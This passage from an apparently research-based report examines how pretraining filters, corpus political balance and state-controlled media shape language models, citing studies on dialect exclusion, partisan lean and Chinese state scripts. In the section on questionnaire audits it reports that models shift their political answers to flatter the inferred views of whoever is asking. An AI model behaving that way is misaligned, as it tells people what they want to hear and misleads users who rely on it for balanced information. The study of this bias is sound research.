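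Stranisci and Hardmeier also checked whether quality filters remove harmful text as a side effect. The Reddit-based classifier removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences were more likely than average to survive. Much of the flagged text that survived may be ordinary history and news, since the most common flagged word on one of the lists was "slave", which appears in any history of slavery.

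In the 2026 study, Stranisci and colleagues tested four toxicity filters and compared groups of people using only the sentences that at least one filter had flagged. C4's list flagged 77% of these sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. Two students read 500 sentences, including some that all four filters had passed, and would have kept 88.5% of those marked for removal. This percentage probably exaggerates the filters' error rate, because the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the filters disagreed. The sentences the students would have kept included medical advice on warts and 54 statements of political opinion.

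### Authors' jobs and regions

Most web pages don't say who wrote them, but many sites have an "about me" or "about us" page. For *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues collected 10.3 million sites with such pages and used a program to extract the creators' interests, jobs and locations. They then took another page at random from each site and ran it through ten filters, six that measure quality and four that check whether a text is in English. For most filters, they asked whose pages would remain if the filter kept only the top-scoring 10%, and whose would be lost if it removed the bottom 10%.

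A copy of the GPT-3 classifier ranked 38% of pages by foreign and other news correspondents in the top tenth, along with 37% of game developers' pages. It ranked 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents' in the bottom tenth. A classifier trained on Wikipedia alone gave higher scores to pages by sopranos, conductors and composers, and lower scores to pages by wedding planners, dental assistants and people who introduced themselves as "momma". Pages by people in less prestigious occupations generally scored slightly lower.

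Not every one of these losses is a lost viewpoint. A home inspector's site is mostly an advertisement, and a corpus with a third fewer such sites has probably lost little. A page's subject also explained more of its score than its author's region or status did. Almost all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay editors. Companies' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

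Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia, and one of the language filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of those pages mix English with Chinese or another language, and local names led the filters to misclassify others as not English. Lucy and colleagues found that the language filters still scored Asian pages lowest after allowing for subject and length. They found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product, so the pattern isn't simply a difference between rich and poor countries.

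Later developers began using language models to rate the quality of text. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 choose which of two texts had better writing style, more facts and trivia, more educational value, or a greater need for expertise. They trained a small model on 250,000 comparisons per criterion to rate documents. They then selected documents at random, giving those with higher ratings better odds, so a document rated two standard deviations above average was about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as an average one.

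Wettig and colleagues applied this method to the AboutMe sites, keeping 10% of pages. Selecting for expertise kept 22% of pages by postdoctoral fellows, but 6% of pages by quilters and 6% by women who called themselves "mommy". Selecting for educational value kept 17% of pages by classroom teachers and 7% each by drummers and DJs. Regions differed little, with every criterion keeping between 8% and 13% of each region's pages.

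These gaps are smaller than the ones Lucy and colleagues found, largely because the pages were selected partly by chance. When Wettig and colleagues took only the highest-rated pages, the gaps widened sharply in every category. How much a filter narrows a corpus therefore depends on both the selection rule and the definition of quality behind the scores.

A model that reads a text might also be better at spotting unreliable news than a word count, because it can judge the content. But GPT-3.5 saw only the text and couldn't check its claims. For the question about facts, it was told to prefer "specific facts and obscure trivia", and a false story can contain plenty of both.

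### The classifiers in current open corpora

Two more recent filters, which produced widely used open corpora, each define quality in their own way. FineWeb-Edu's classifier imitates the ratings that Llama-3-70B, a Meta model, gave pages for educational value. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that the version with the stricter threshold keeps 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb, the corpus it starts from.

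The classifier for the other corpus, DCLM, selects text that resembles answers to questions. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), its good examples are synthetic instructions with responses and highly rated answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM, also tried a GPT-3-style mixture of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages as good examples. It compared filters by the test scores of models trained on the text each filter kept.

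A local strike report does not obviously fit either definition, because it is not a lesson and doesn't answer a question. Both filters also keep only the highest-scoring pages, and this kind of rule widened the gaps in Wettig and colleagues' experiment. The FineWeb-Edu filter plausibly favours teachers over drummers, as their educational criterion did, but they tested a different classifier.

Deas and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since they measured how much African American Language is in 12 open corpora, including these two:

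| Corpus | Documents labelled African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The share in FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of that in FineWeb. Even the highest figure in the table is tiny given that Black Americans make up more than a tenth of the US population, though not all of them use the variety and few people write as they speak. The drop between corpora is better evidence than any single percentage, because labelling errors affect every corpus. It may still overstate the loss of everyday speech, because song lyrics and lists of rappers' names cause labelling errors, and an educational filter would remove those too.

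Deas and colleagues then ran 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages in African American Language and in what they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 favoured the mainstream pages. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as an example of good text, even though few texts are written in more standard English. The African American Language pages were also about a third shorter, which could account for part of the gap, since most quality classifiers in the AboutMe study gave longer pages higher scores.

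Adding more text in African American English to training data would not automatically help the people who speak it. Native speakers judged that 51% of the C4 documents in which they recognised the variety were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts imitating the style. Deas and colleagues also warn that collecting people's speech without their consent threatens their privacy. They cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answer in mainstream English, so a model may need to understand the variety without replying in it.

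It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that some, including those on GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention how the developers filtered harmful text.

### From excluded text to trained models

The findings about schools, jobs, regions and dialects describe which text a filter would keep or remove. None of those studies tested whether a model trained on the remaining text performs worse on questions about rural schools or on text in African American Language. It plausibly would, because a model can't learn from pages it never trained on. But a filter that halves a group's share of a very large corpus may still leave enough for a model to learn from, and post-training can change how the model uses what it learned.

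Other researchers did train models on filtered text, but they tested general skills. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Gao trained models of 1.3 billion parameters (weights) on text that had passed GPT-3-style filters of varying strictness. According to a summary by Gururangan and colleagues, aggressive filtering made the models worse at their tasks. Wettig and colleagues also trained models of that size and found that those trained on text with high educational value did better on average than those trained on a random selection, but they did not test how the models treated quilters or drummers.

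The choice of filter clearly affects what a model is good at. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares a model trained on FineWeb-Edu with one trained on DCLM. The first did better on tests that resemble school exams, and the second did better on tests of common sense, which the paper attributes to DCLM's more conversational style. The final training data combined the two corpora.

That experience suggests one reason the exclusions persist. Developers usually pick the filter that produces the highest-scoring models on standard tests. Deas and colleagues note that these tests draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, which contain hardly any African American Language. A filter can therefore remove nearly all of it without lowering any score, and developers see no sign that anything is missing.

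Larger models may also need strict filters less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do as well when trained on unfiltered web text as on the better of the filtered sets, while a model with a billion parameters did best when trained on the unfiltered text. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, so they don't show that a model trained on unfiltered text would be as truthful as one trained on filtered text. If the result holds for much bigger models, though, developers could readmit much of the discarded writing with little loss of general ability.

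## The political leaning of open training corpora

A filter that selects for certain subjects and styles of writing might also select for one side in politics. Outsiders can test this only on open corpora. In 2026, researchers compared the training data of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, with the models' positions on eight policy issues. Both the data and the models leaned left, and the lean was similar across corpora with different filters.

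### Counting left- and right-leaning documents

The researchers took a random sample from each dataset and used language models to label each sampled document as left, neutral or right. For Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, they drew 299,915 documents from a main pretraining corpus of 22.4 terabytes. With a sample that large, the sampling error in the share of left-leaning documents is only about a tenth of a percentage point, so labelling errors matter far more.

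The labelling instructions list three kinds of evidence: partisan vocabulary, policy positions, and what a document stresses or leaves out. The vocabulary examples include "death tax" and "estate tax", which Gentzkow and Shapiro counted in newspapers. To test the labels, the researchers used 4,434 news articles that human annotators had rated from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right). In an earlier version of the study, the classifier agreed with the annotators on 75% of the articles.

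| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3, main pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3, late pretraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Olmo 3 fine-tuning examples | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

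About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral, so small classification errors can distort the ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. Suppose a sample of 100,000 documents contains 2,000 from each side, and the classifier labels all of those correctly but mislabels 2% of the 96,000 neutral documents as left-leaning. It would label 3,920 documents left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning, a ratio of almost two to one in a balanced corpus.

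Language models may well make errors of this kind. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) reports that GPT-4 placed news outlets slightly further left than the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check did. However, the researchers' own classifier had the most trouble with left-leaning articles, which it often labeled neutral, and that would make the ratios too low.

The researchers therefore added a check that doesn't rely on a program to judge documents. They looked up the web address of each news article and counted how many came from outlets with a known leaning. Left-leaning outlets supplied more articles than right-leaning ones in all three pretraining corpora they checked. In Olmo 2's main corpus, for example, 2,624 documents came from left-leaning outlets and 486 from right-leaning ones, a split of 59% to 41% after the researchers' weighting. The ratio is 5.4 in the raw counts but about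 1.5 in the weighted shares, so this check is much better evidence for the direction of the lean than for its size. It also covers only about 1% of the sample and depends on the raters' judgment of each outlet.

The post-training sets contain less political text but lean further left. Some of that lean may come from safety training. Stereotypes, discrimination and respect were common topics in Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples, and the classifier treats support for social justice as a sign of left-leaning text. It could therefore label a polite refusal to write a racist joke as left-leaning, even though many conservatives would also refuse.

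### Comparing the data with the models

The researchers tested the models' positions with 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. On these websites, voters respond to policy proposals and see which party agrees with them most. One statement proposes free childcare for at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counts as support for an expanded welfare state.

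Each statement came in six versions, including a negation and one with the opposite meaning, and the researchers combined each version with 12 different instructions. They sampled 30 answers to each combination, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance on an issue is then

stance = average of (*a* × *r*) over all statements on that issue

where *a* is 1 if agreeing with the statement supports the policy and −1 if it opposes it, and *r* is the model's response, from −1 for disagreement to 1 for agreement. A model that always agrees with a pro-welfare statement and always disagrees with an anti-welfare one gets a stance of 1.

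The researchers scored the training data on the same issues. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled documents as supporting a policy, opposing it or neither. The score is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the sum of the two. In Olmo 2's main corpus, 4,219 documents supported a "liberal society" (civil rights, gender equality and protection of minorities) and 1,137 opposed it, for a score of 0.58.

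The data and the models mostly pointed the same way. They favoured the welfare state, environmental protection, international cooperation and a liberal society, and opposed free-market economics, budget cuts and restrictions on migration. On law and order, both had weak stances. Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset, the average correlation was 0.88:

| Model | Data | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
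|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning examples | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after preference training | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 final version | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

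These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Each correlation uses only eight data points, one per issue, so the intervals are wide, and Pythia's includes zero. The researchers attribute this to Pythia's many invalid answers. Five of the seven pairings come from Olmo 3, so the average does not summarize seven independent tests.

The eight points also fall into two groups, four policies that the left usually favours and four that the right does. A crude model that fully supported the first four and fully opposed the others would have stances that correlate at 0.93 with the scores for Olmo 2's main corpus, without training on any documents. A correlation of 0.88 therefore shows that a model and its data lean the same way, but it is little evidence that the model follows its data issue by issue.

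The correlations also cannot identify a model's own corpus as the source of its views, because different corpora can have nearly identical scores. RefinedWeb's scores correlate at 0.997 with those of the Pile. Falcon 2's stances correlate at 0.88 with RefinedWeb's, so they must also correlate above 0.8 with the Pile's, even though Falcon 2 did not train on the Pile.

The researchers say their results don't establish causation, but a model trained to predict text would probably pick up the balance of opinion in it. The Olmo 3 base model leaned the same way as the post-trained version, but less strongly, which suggests that the lean began in pretraining and grew in post-training. This evidence comes from a single model family, because only Olmo 3 had open data for every stage of training.

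### What different filters changed

The four pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other. This counts against the view that developers' choices of filter give models their politics, since corpora with different filters should then lean in different directions, or at least feature different causes. The two more heavily curated corpora, Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3, also had the lowest ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents.

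The average correlation of 0.96 slightly overstates the agreement. It includes the correlations between Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3, which come from the same developers, and between RefinedWeb and the Pile, the two least curated corpora. The four correlations between a more curated corpus and a less curated one average 0.94. The two groups of policies also inflate these correlations.

A correlation also ignores the strength of stances. If one corpus scored 0.2 on every left-leaning policy and −0.2 on every right-leaning one, and another scored 0.6 and −0.6, the two would correlate perfectly. The researchers therefore tested strength separately, comparing each of the two less curated corpora with each of the two more curated ones on all eight issues. They found significant differences in 15 of the 32 comparisons. These included all four comparisons on foreign policy and all four on economic policy,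 where stances in one corpus were about twice as strong as in the other, but none on law and order or budget cuts. Filtering is therefore associated with differences in strength on some issues, but the corpora also differ in age and in the sources their developers chose, so filtering may not be the cause.

A bigger limitation is that developers had filtered all four corpora. Even the Pile's web text had passed a GPT-3-style classifier. The shared lean could come from the English-language web itself or from a bias shared by all the filters. To find out which, researchers would have to label a sample of a raw crawl before and after each filter. Until then, the web seems the more likely source, because the other explanation requires filters as different as simple rules and trained classifiers to have the same political bias.

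This doesn't contradict the findings about which groups' writing the filters discard. A filter could, for example, remove most text in African American Language without changing the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text.

### Training models on partisan text

In an experiment reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two small language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each of six corpora of about the same size. Three corpora contained news, one each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and three contained posts from Reddit forums sorted the same way. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10.

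Feng and colleagues adapted the questionnaire to each model, since neither could fill it in as a person would. RoBERTa predicts missing words, so the researchers gave it a statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a response, which another program classified.

Training generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the text. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small. News changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 0.64 points, and Reddit posts by 1.60. Training on more partisan text for longer did not push RoBERTa to the extremes. Feng and colleagues suggest that the original pretraining is hard to override. If so, a publisher's archive added late to a corpus would have little effect on a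 model's politics.

When Feng and colleagues trained the partisan models to detect misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning media and more lenient with outlets such as CNN, and the right-leaning versions did the reverse. A combination of the partisan models reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the best single one. Feng and colleagues credit the mix of perspectives, but combining models usually improves accuracy anyway, and they did not report results for a combination of models with the same politics.

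These models are tiny by today's standards, and a later experiment raises doubts about the test itself. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small chat models on eight datasets, four political and four neutral. The neutral datasets shifted the models' scores about as often as the political ones did, and Mistral's scores changed significantly after fine-tuning on each of the eight. Since neutral text can shift the scores, a changed score is weak evidence that a model has absorbed anyone's politics.

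Kamal and colleagues counted how often scores changed, but did not compare left-leaning text with right-leaning text. Feng and colleagues did, and their models' scores mostly shifted in the expected direction, which random disturbance would not explain. The 2023 result therefore still supports a weaker claim, that partisan text can move a model's answers. A proper follow-up would be to train two modern models from scratch on corpora that differ only in their political balance.

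### Do questionnaires measure a model's politics?

The corpus study and Feng and colleagues both judged models by their responses to short political statements. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argued that such responses are weak evidence of what models do in ordinary use. When they gave ten chat models the Political Compass statements and the four possible answers without requiring a choice, four of the models never chose an answer. Most earlier studies had avoided this by ordering the model to pick one.

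The wording of the question also affected the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten near-identical wordings, its position on the political compass moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, though it always stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

Defenders of questionnaires point to consistency across tests. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work by Rozado in which models leaned the same way on many different tests. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which covers eight models in 14 languages, agrees that a single run of the test is unreliable but reports that averaging over many wordings, languages and formats gives stable estimates. The corpus study did much of this averaging, with 2,160 answers per statement,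 though only in English. Its evidence is weaker for base models, which account for four of its seven correlations. According to *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), other researchers found that base models' answers varied too much with the wording for surveys to assess them.

A model's average political leaning can be stable and still depend on the questioner's apparent identity. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three questionnaires to six leading models, all of which leaned left. On the 500 most partisan items from American opinion surveys, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the figure fell to 14–43%. Introducing the questioner as a progressive Democrat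 raised it only to 85–93%. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that models also adapt to a user's stated politics in open-ended writing.

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits measure an interaction between the model and the person it infers is asking. By default, that person seems to be an academic who expects left-leaning answers. They accept that models lean left by default. Their result is mildly reassuring about what a corpus leaves out, because the models had evidently learned enough conservative opinion to produce it for someone who asked, even if pretraining data contain two left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

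A model's measured leaning also depends on the type of question. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting advice questionnaire similar to the source of the corpus study's 239 statements, and the models leaned left. He then gave nine flagship models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. Eight answered often enough to analyse, and most of these agreed most closely with centrist and centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

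That comparison is flawed because Switzerland held these referendums between March 2021 and March 2026, so the models may have learned many of the results in training. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority 97.9% of the time. A model that repeats memorized results will look centrist if centrist parties usually win. Still, the stances in the corpus study describe how models respond to short statements, and they may not carry over to real decisions. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) had a model advise German voters on which party matched their views. It recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended the left-wing Die Linke.

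Researchers can also measure political leaning without questionnaires. *IssueBench* (2025) builds about 2.5 million prompts by combining 3,916 templates, taken from real requests for writing help, with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) compares the vocabulary of models' policy recommendations with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, as Gentzkow and Shapiro did for newspapers. Applying either method to models with open training data would better test whether the lean in a corpus reaches the text that people request.

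### Why the ratio doesn't measure pluralism or truth

Suppose one corpus contains 2,000 articles from one left-leaning newspaper and 1,000 from one right-leaning newspaper, while another contains ten articles from each of 200 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning newspapers. Both corpora have two left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, but the concentration index by outlet is about 5,556 for the first and 33 for the second. Adding another 1,000 articles from the same right-leaning newspaper would balance the first corpus without adding a new publisher.

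The ratio also reduces every disagreement to left versus right. In the parcel depot strike, left-leaning and right-leaning columnists might both rely on the employer's figures, and a corpus with equal numbers of their columns would contain nothing from the sorters. Disputes between town and country, or between unions and environmentalists, may not show up in the ratio. The classifier also uses an American definition of left and right (its instructions define left-leaning text as favouring "Democratic/progressive viewpoints"), while the 239 statements come from European politics.

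There is also no obvious ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents to aim for. Developers could try to match the electorate, the published press or the web as a whole, and the ratio would depend on both that choice and the country. The researchers do not argue for equal numbers of each, and point out that giving every opinion equal space could mean including defenses of Nazism.

Equal numbers of documents from each side would not make a corpus more accurate either. The classifier rates a document's slant without checking its claims, so a false story about armed guards at the depot counts as much as an accurate report of 84 injuries. If one side's documents on some subject are more often wrong, adding more of them to balance the corpus would make it less accurate.

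## State-controlled media in training data

In a country where the government controls the press, a developer could collect every published page and still have only one side's account. Checking the balance between left and right would reveal little about this problem. Suppose the parcel depot strike happened in such a country, and a ministry sent newspapers a script based on the employer's figures and banned other reports. Two hundred sites might accurately report the 40,000 delayed parcels, but none would mention the 84 injuries. A corpus built from those sites would reflect the employer's viewpoint even though its developers had made no political choices.

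Waight, Yang and colleagues ran six studies of how state control of the media affects chatbots (*State media control influences large language models*, Nature, May 2026). Five concern China, and the last compares 37 other countries. They accept that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best explains all six.

### Official wording in a Chinese corpus

In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched for government text in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl that contains about 189 million Chinese documents. They compared its web pages with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They scored each pair of page and article from 0 to 1 by the overlap in their five-word sequences, and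 counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants read a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese corpus. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Pages about football and the weather matched at around the overall rate.

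Waight and colleagues also report that matches were about 41 times as common as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure compares copies of the state's text anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site, so it ignores copies of Wikipedia elsewhere. When they made the fairer comparison, searching for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state's, 0.13% of documents matched and the ratio fell to about 12, which is still a large gap.

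Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a government or news site that the researchers could identify, so blocking all those sites would miss about 88% of the matches. It would also remove 7.64% of all the Chinese documents, and by these figures only about one in 38 of the removed documents would be a match. A more complete list of sites would catch more, but the copies are spread widely. The ten sites with the most matches had about 21,000 between them, less than 1% of the total, and they included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer.

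The 1.64% measures how far official wording has spread, not how many pages support the government. Most matching pages share only some passages with a script, and a page may quote a script to criticise it. On the other hand, the researchers had only some of the state's output, and searching a corpus cannot measure the criticism that censors deleted or that writers were afraid to publish.

### From the corpus to the model

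OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so in the second study Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state media in the companies' models. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They then gave five models the first ten words of each and checked how closely the continuation resembled the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a share as of the other phrases.

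A model's ability to complete a slogan is good evidence that the wording was in its training data, but weaker evidence that it trained on state newspapers, because a slogan repeated on thousands of company websites would have the same effect. The researchers therefore also tested three-sentence passages, chosen at random from scripts that many newspapers had printed, and report that models could reproduce some of those too. Completing a slogan doesn't mean that a model will agree with it when asked about China.

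Only the third study changed what a model trained on and measured the result. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta whose original corpus contained very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. One version trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media about similar subjects, and a third on general web text. They gave every version the same post-training in English, then asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each version's answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of a version without the extra Chinese text. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

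After 6,400 scripted articles, the score was nearly 80%. The other two kinds of text also raised the score, but by less, so some of the effect comes from training on any Chinese text. The researchers also asked the models whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on web text answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

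The experiment shows that scripted news can cause such a shift, but not how large the shift is in a commercial model. The score counts how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. Llama 2 was also trained on the scripts last, and recent text tends to influence a model most. In a commercial corpus, the scripts are a small part of the mixture, and extensive post-training follows.

### The same question in two languages

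The extra training affected answers in Chinese most. It had a smaller effect in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and some effect in English. If commercial models learned from official text in the same way, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

The fourth study tested this prediction on GPT-3.5. The researchers asked it political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine assistants could compare each pair without knowing which language each answer came from. On questions about China, the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they picked it 52.8% of the time, close to chance, so the model was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese. In a larger test with language models as judges, the figure was 68.8% for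 Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus.

State control may not be the cause of this gap. Chinese writers free of official influence might still praise China more than English-language writers do. Models also adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel found with American partisans, so they may answer a question in Chinese as if for a Chinese reader. The gap also doesn't show which answer is more accurate, because the English-language press has its own framing of China.

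In the fifth study, Waight and colleagues repeated the test with real questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. They took 822 from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The pattern held, so the wording of the researchers' own questions probably didn't produce it. But such questions may be rare. The researchers estimate that about 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese conversations open with a request related to Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, nearly half of the users asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, and 30% asked for information or an opinion.

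The sixth study covers 37 countries that each have at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in that language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more the models tended to favour its government when answering in the local language. In the countries with the freest press, the language made little difference or the local answers were slightly more critical. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, which suggests that it isn't a general effect of using those languages.

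This extends the finding well beyond China, but it is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. The 70% rule also excludes languages that several countries share, so the sample leaves out Russia and every Arab country, where state media are large.

### The replication on newer models

*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article in Good Authority by the paper's authors, explains that the paper spent almost a year and a half in review and that companies had retired most of the tested models by the time it came out. The authors therefore reran the audits on models that were current in spring 2026. The *Model Audit* page on the project's website covers nine of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.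 Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language across 38 countries.

The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases. Some of that increase may come from changes in the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the researchers now accept a match anywhere in a model's reply, and they allowed the newer models up to 256 tokens but the older ones only 64. A longer reply has more chances to contain a match. The researchers also instructed the newer models to continue the text without comment. However, these changes apply to both state phrases and phrases from ordinary web text, and the newer models still completed the state phrases at least as often.

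Comparing a model's answers across languages can fail to detect bias if the model favours a government in all of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the more favourable answer in Chinese only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore also compares different models in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Its developer is subject to Chinese regulation, so its answers may reflect post-training more than the contents of the web.

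### State media in 114 languages

In languages with less text online than Chinese, a few state media outlets can supply much of it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for pages from outlets listed by State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing duplicates across the whole collection.

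Their definition of state media includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they divided outlets into those with editorial independence and those that a government controls. Multiplying the two percentages they report for each language gives the share of all its pages that come from controlled outlets:

| Language | Pages from state media | Controlled outlets' share of those pages | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
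|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues found that state media supplied only 0.2% of Chinese pages. Waight and colleagues found official wording in about eight times that share of another corpus. The two studies used different corpora and lists, but Li and colleagues also counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, not copies elsewhere, which probably explains much of the difference. If so, their figures for other languages may also understate how far official text has spread.

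State media make up between 0.2% and 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. But the share of those state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, which could distort the trend. Labels from 2022 give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

State-controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose mostly because independent outlets largely disappeared from the data. State media fell from 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Over that period, controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after mid-2024 to publishers opting out of crawling. Public broadcasters may have good reasons to opt out of training, but the corpus becomes less diverse if they do and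 state-controlled broadcasters don't. These figures exclude private newspapers, so they don't show what happened to English-language news as a whole.

FDD's *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report from an American think tank, similarly argues that when chatbots retrieve sources, they often send users to state media because it is free to read, while prominent Western outlets have paywalls and block crawlers. This fits Carragher's finding that commercial outlets got fewer citations relative to their traffic than state-controlled ones.

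### A filter for Russian propaganda

One remedy is to remove state propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for an open 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. The model's training data came partly from CulturaX and FineWeb-2.

Tilde first removed whole websites, in every language. It used public blacklists and its own, which covered Russian state outlets under European Union sanctions and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. They also covered the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Investigators cited by Bergmanis and colleagues believe that the network's main purpose is to get its articles into models' training data. Waight and colleagues, by contrast, have no evidence that governments have deliberately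 tried to influence models, though they expect governments to try.

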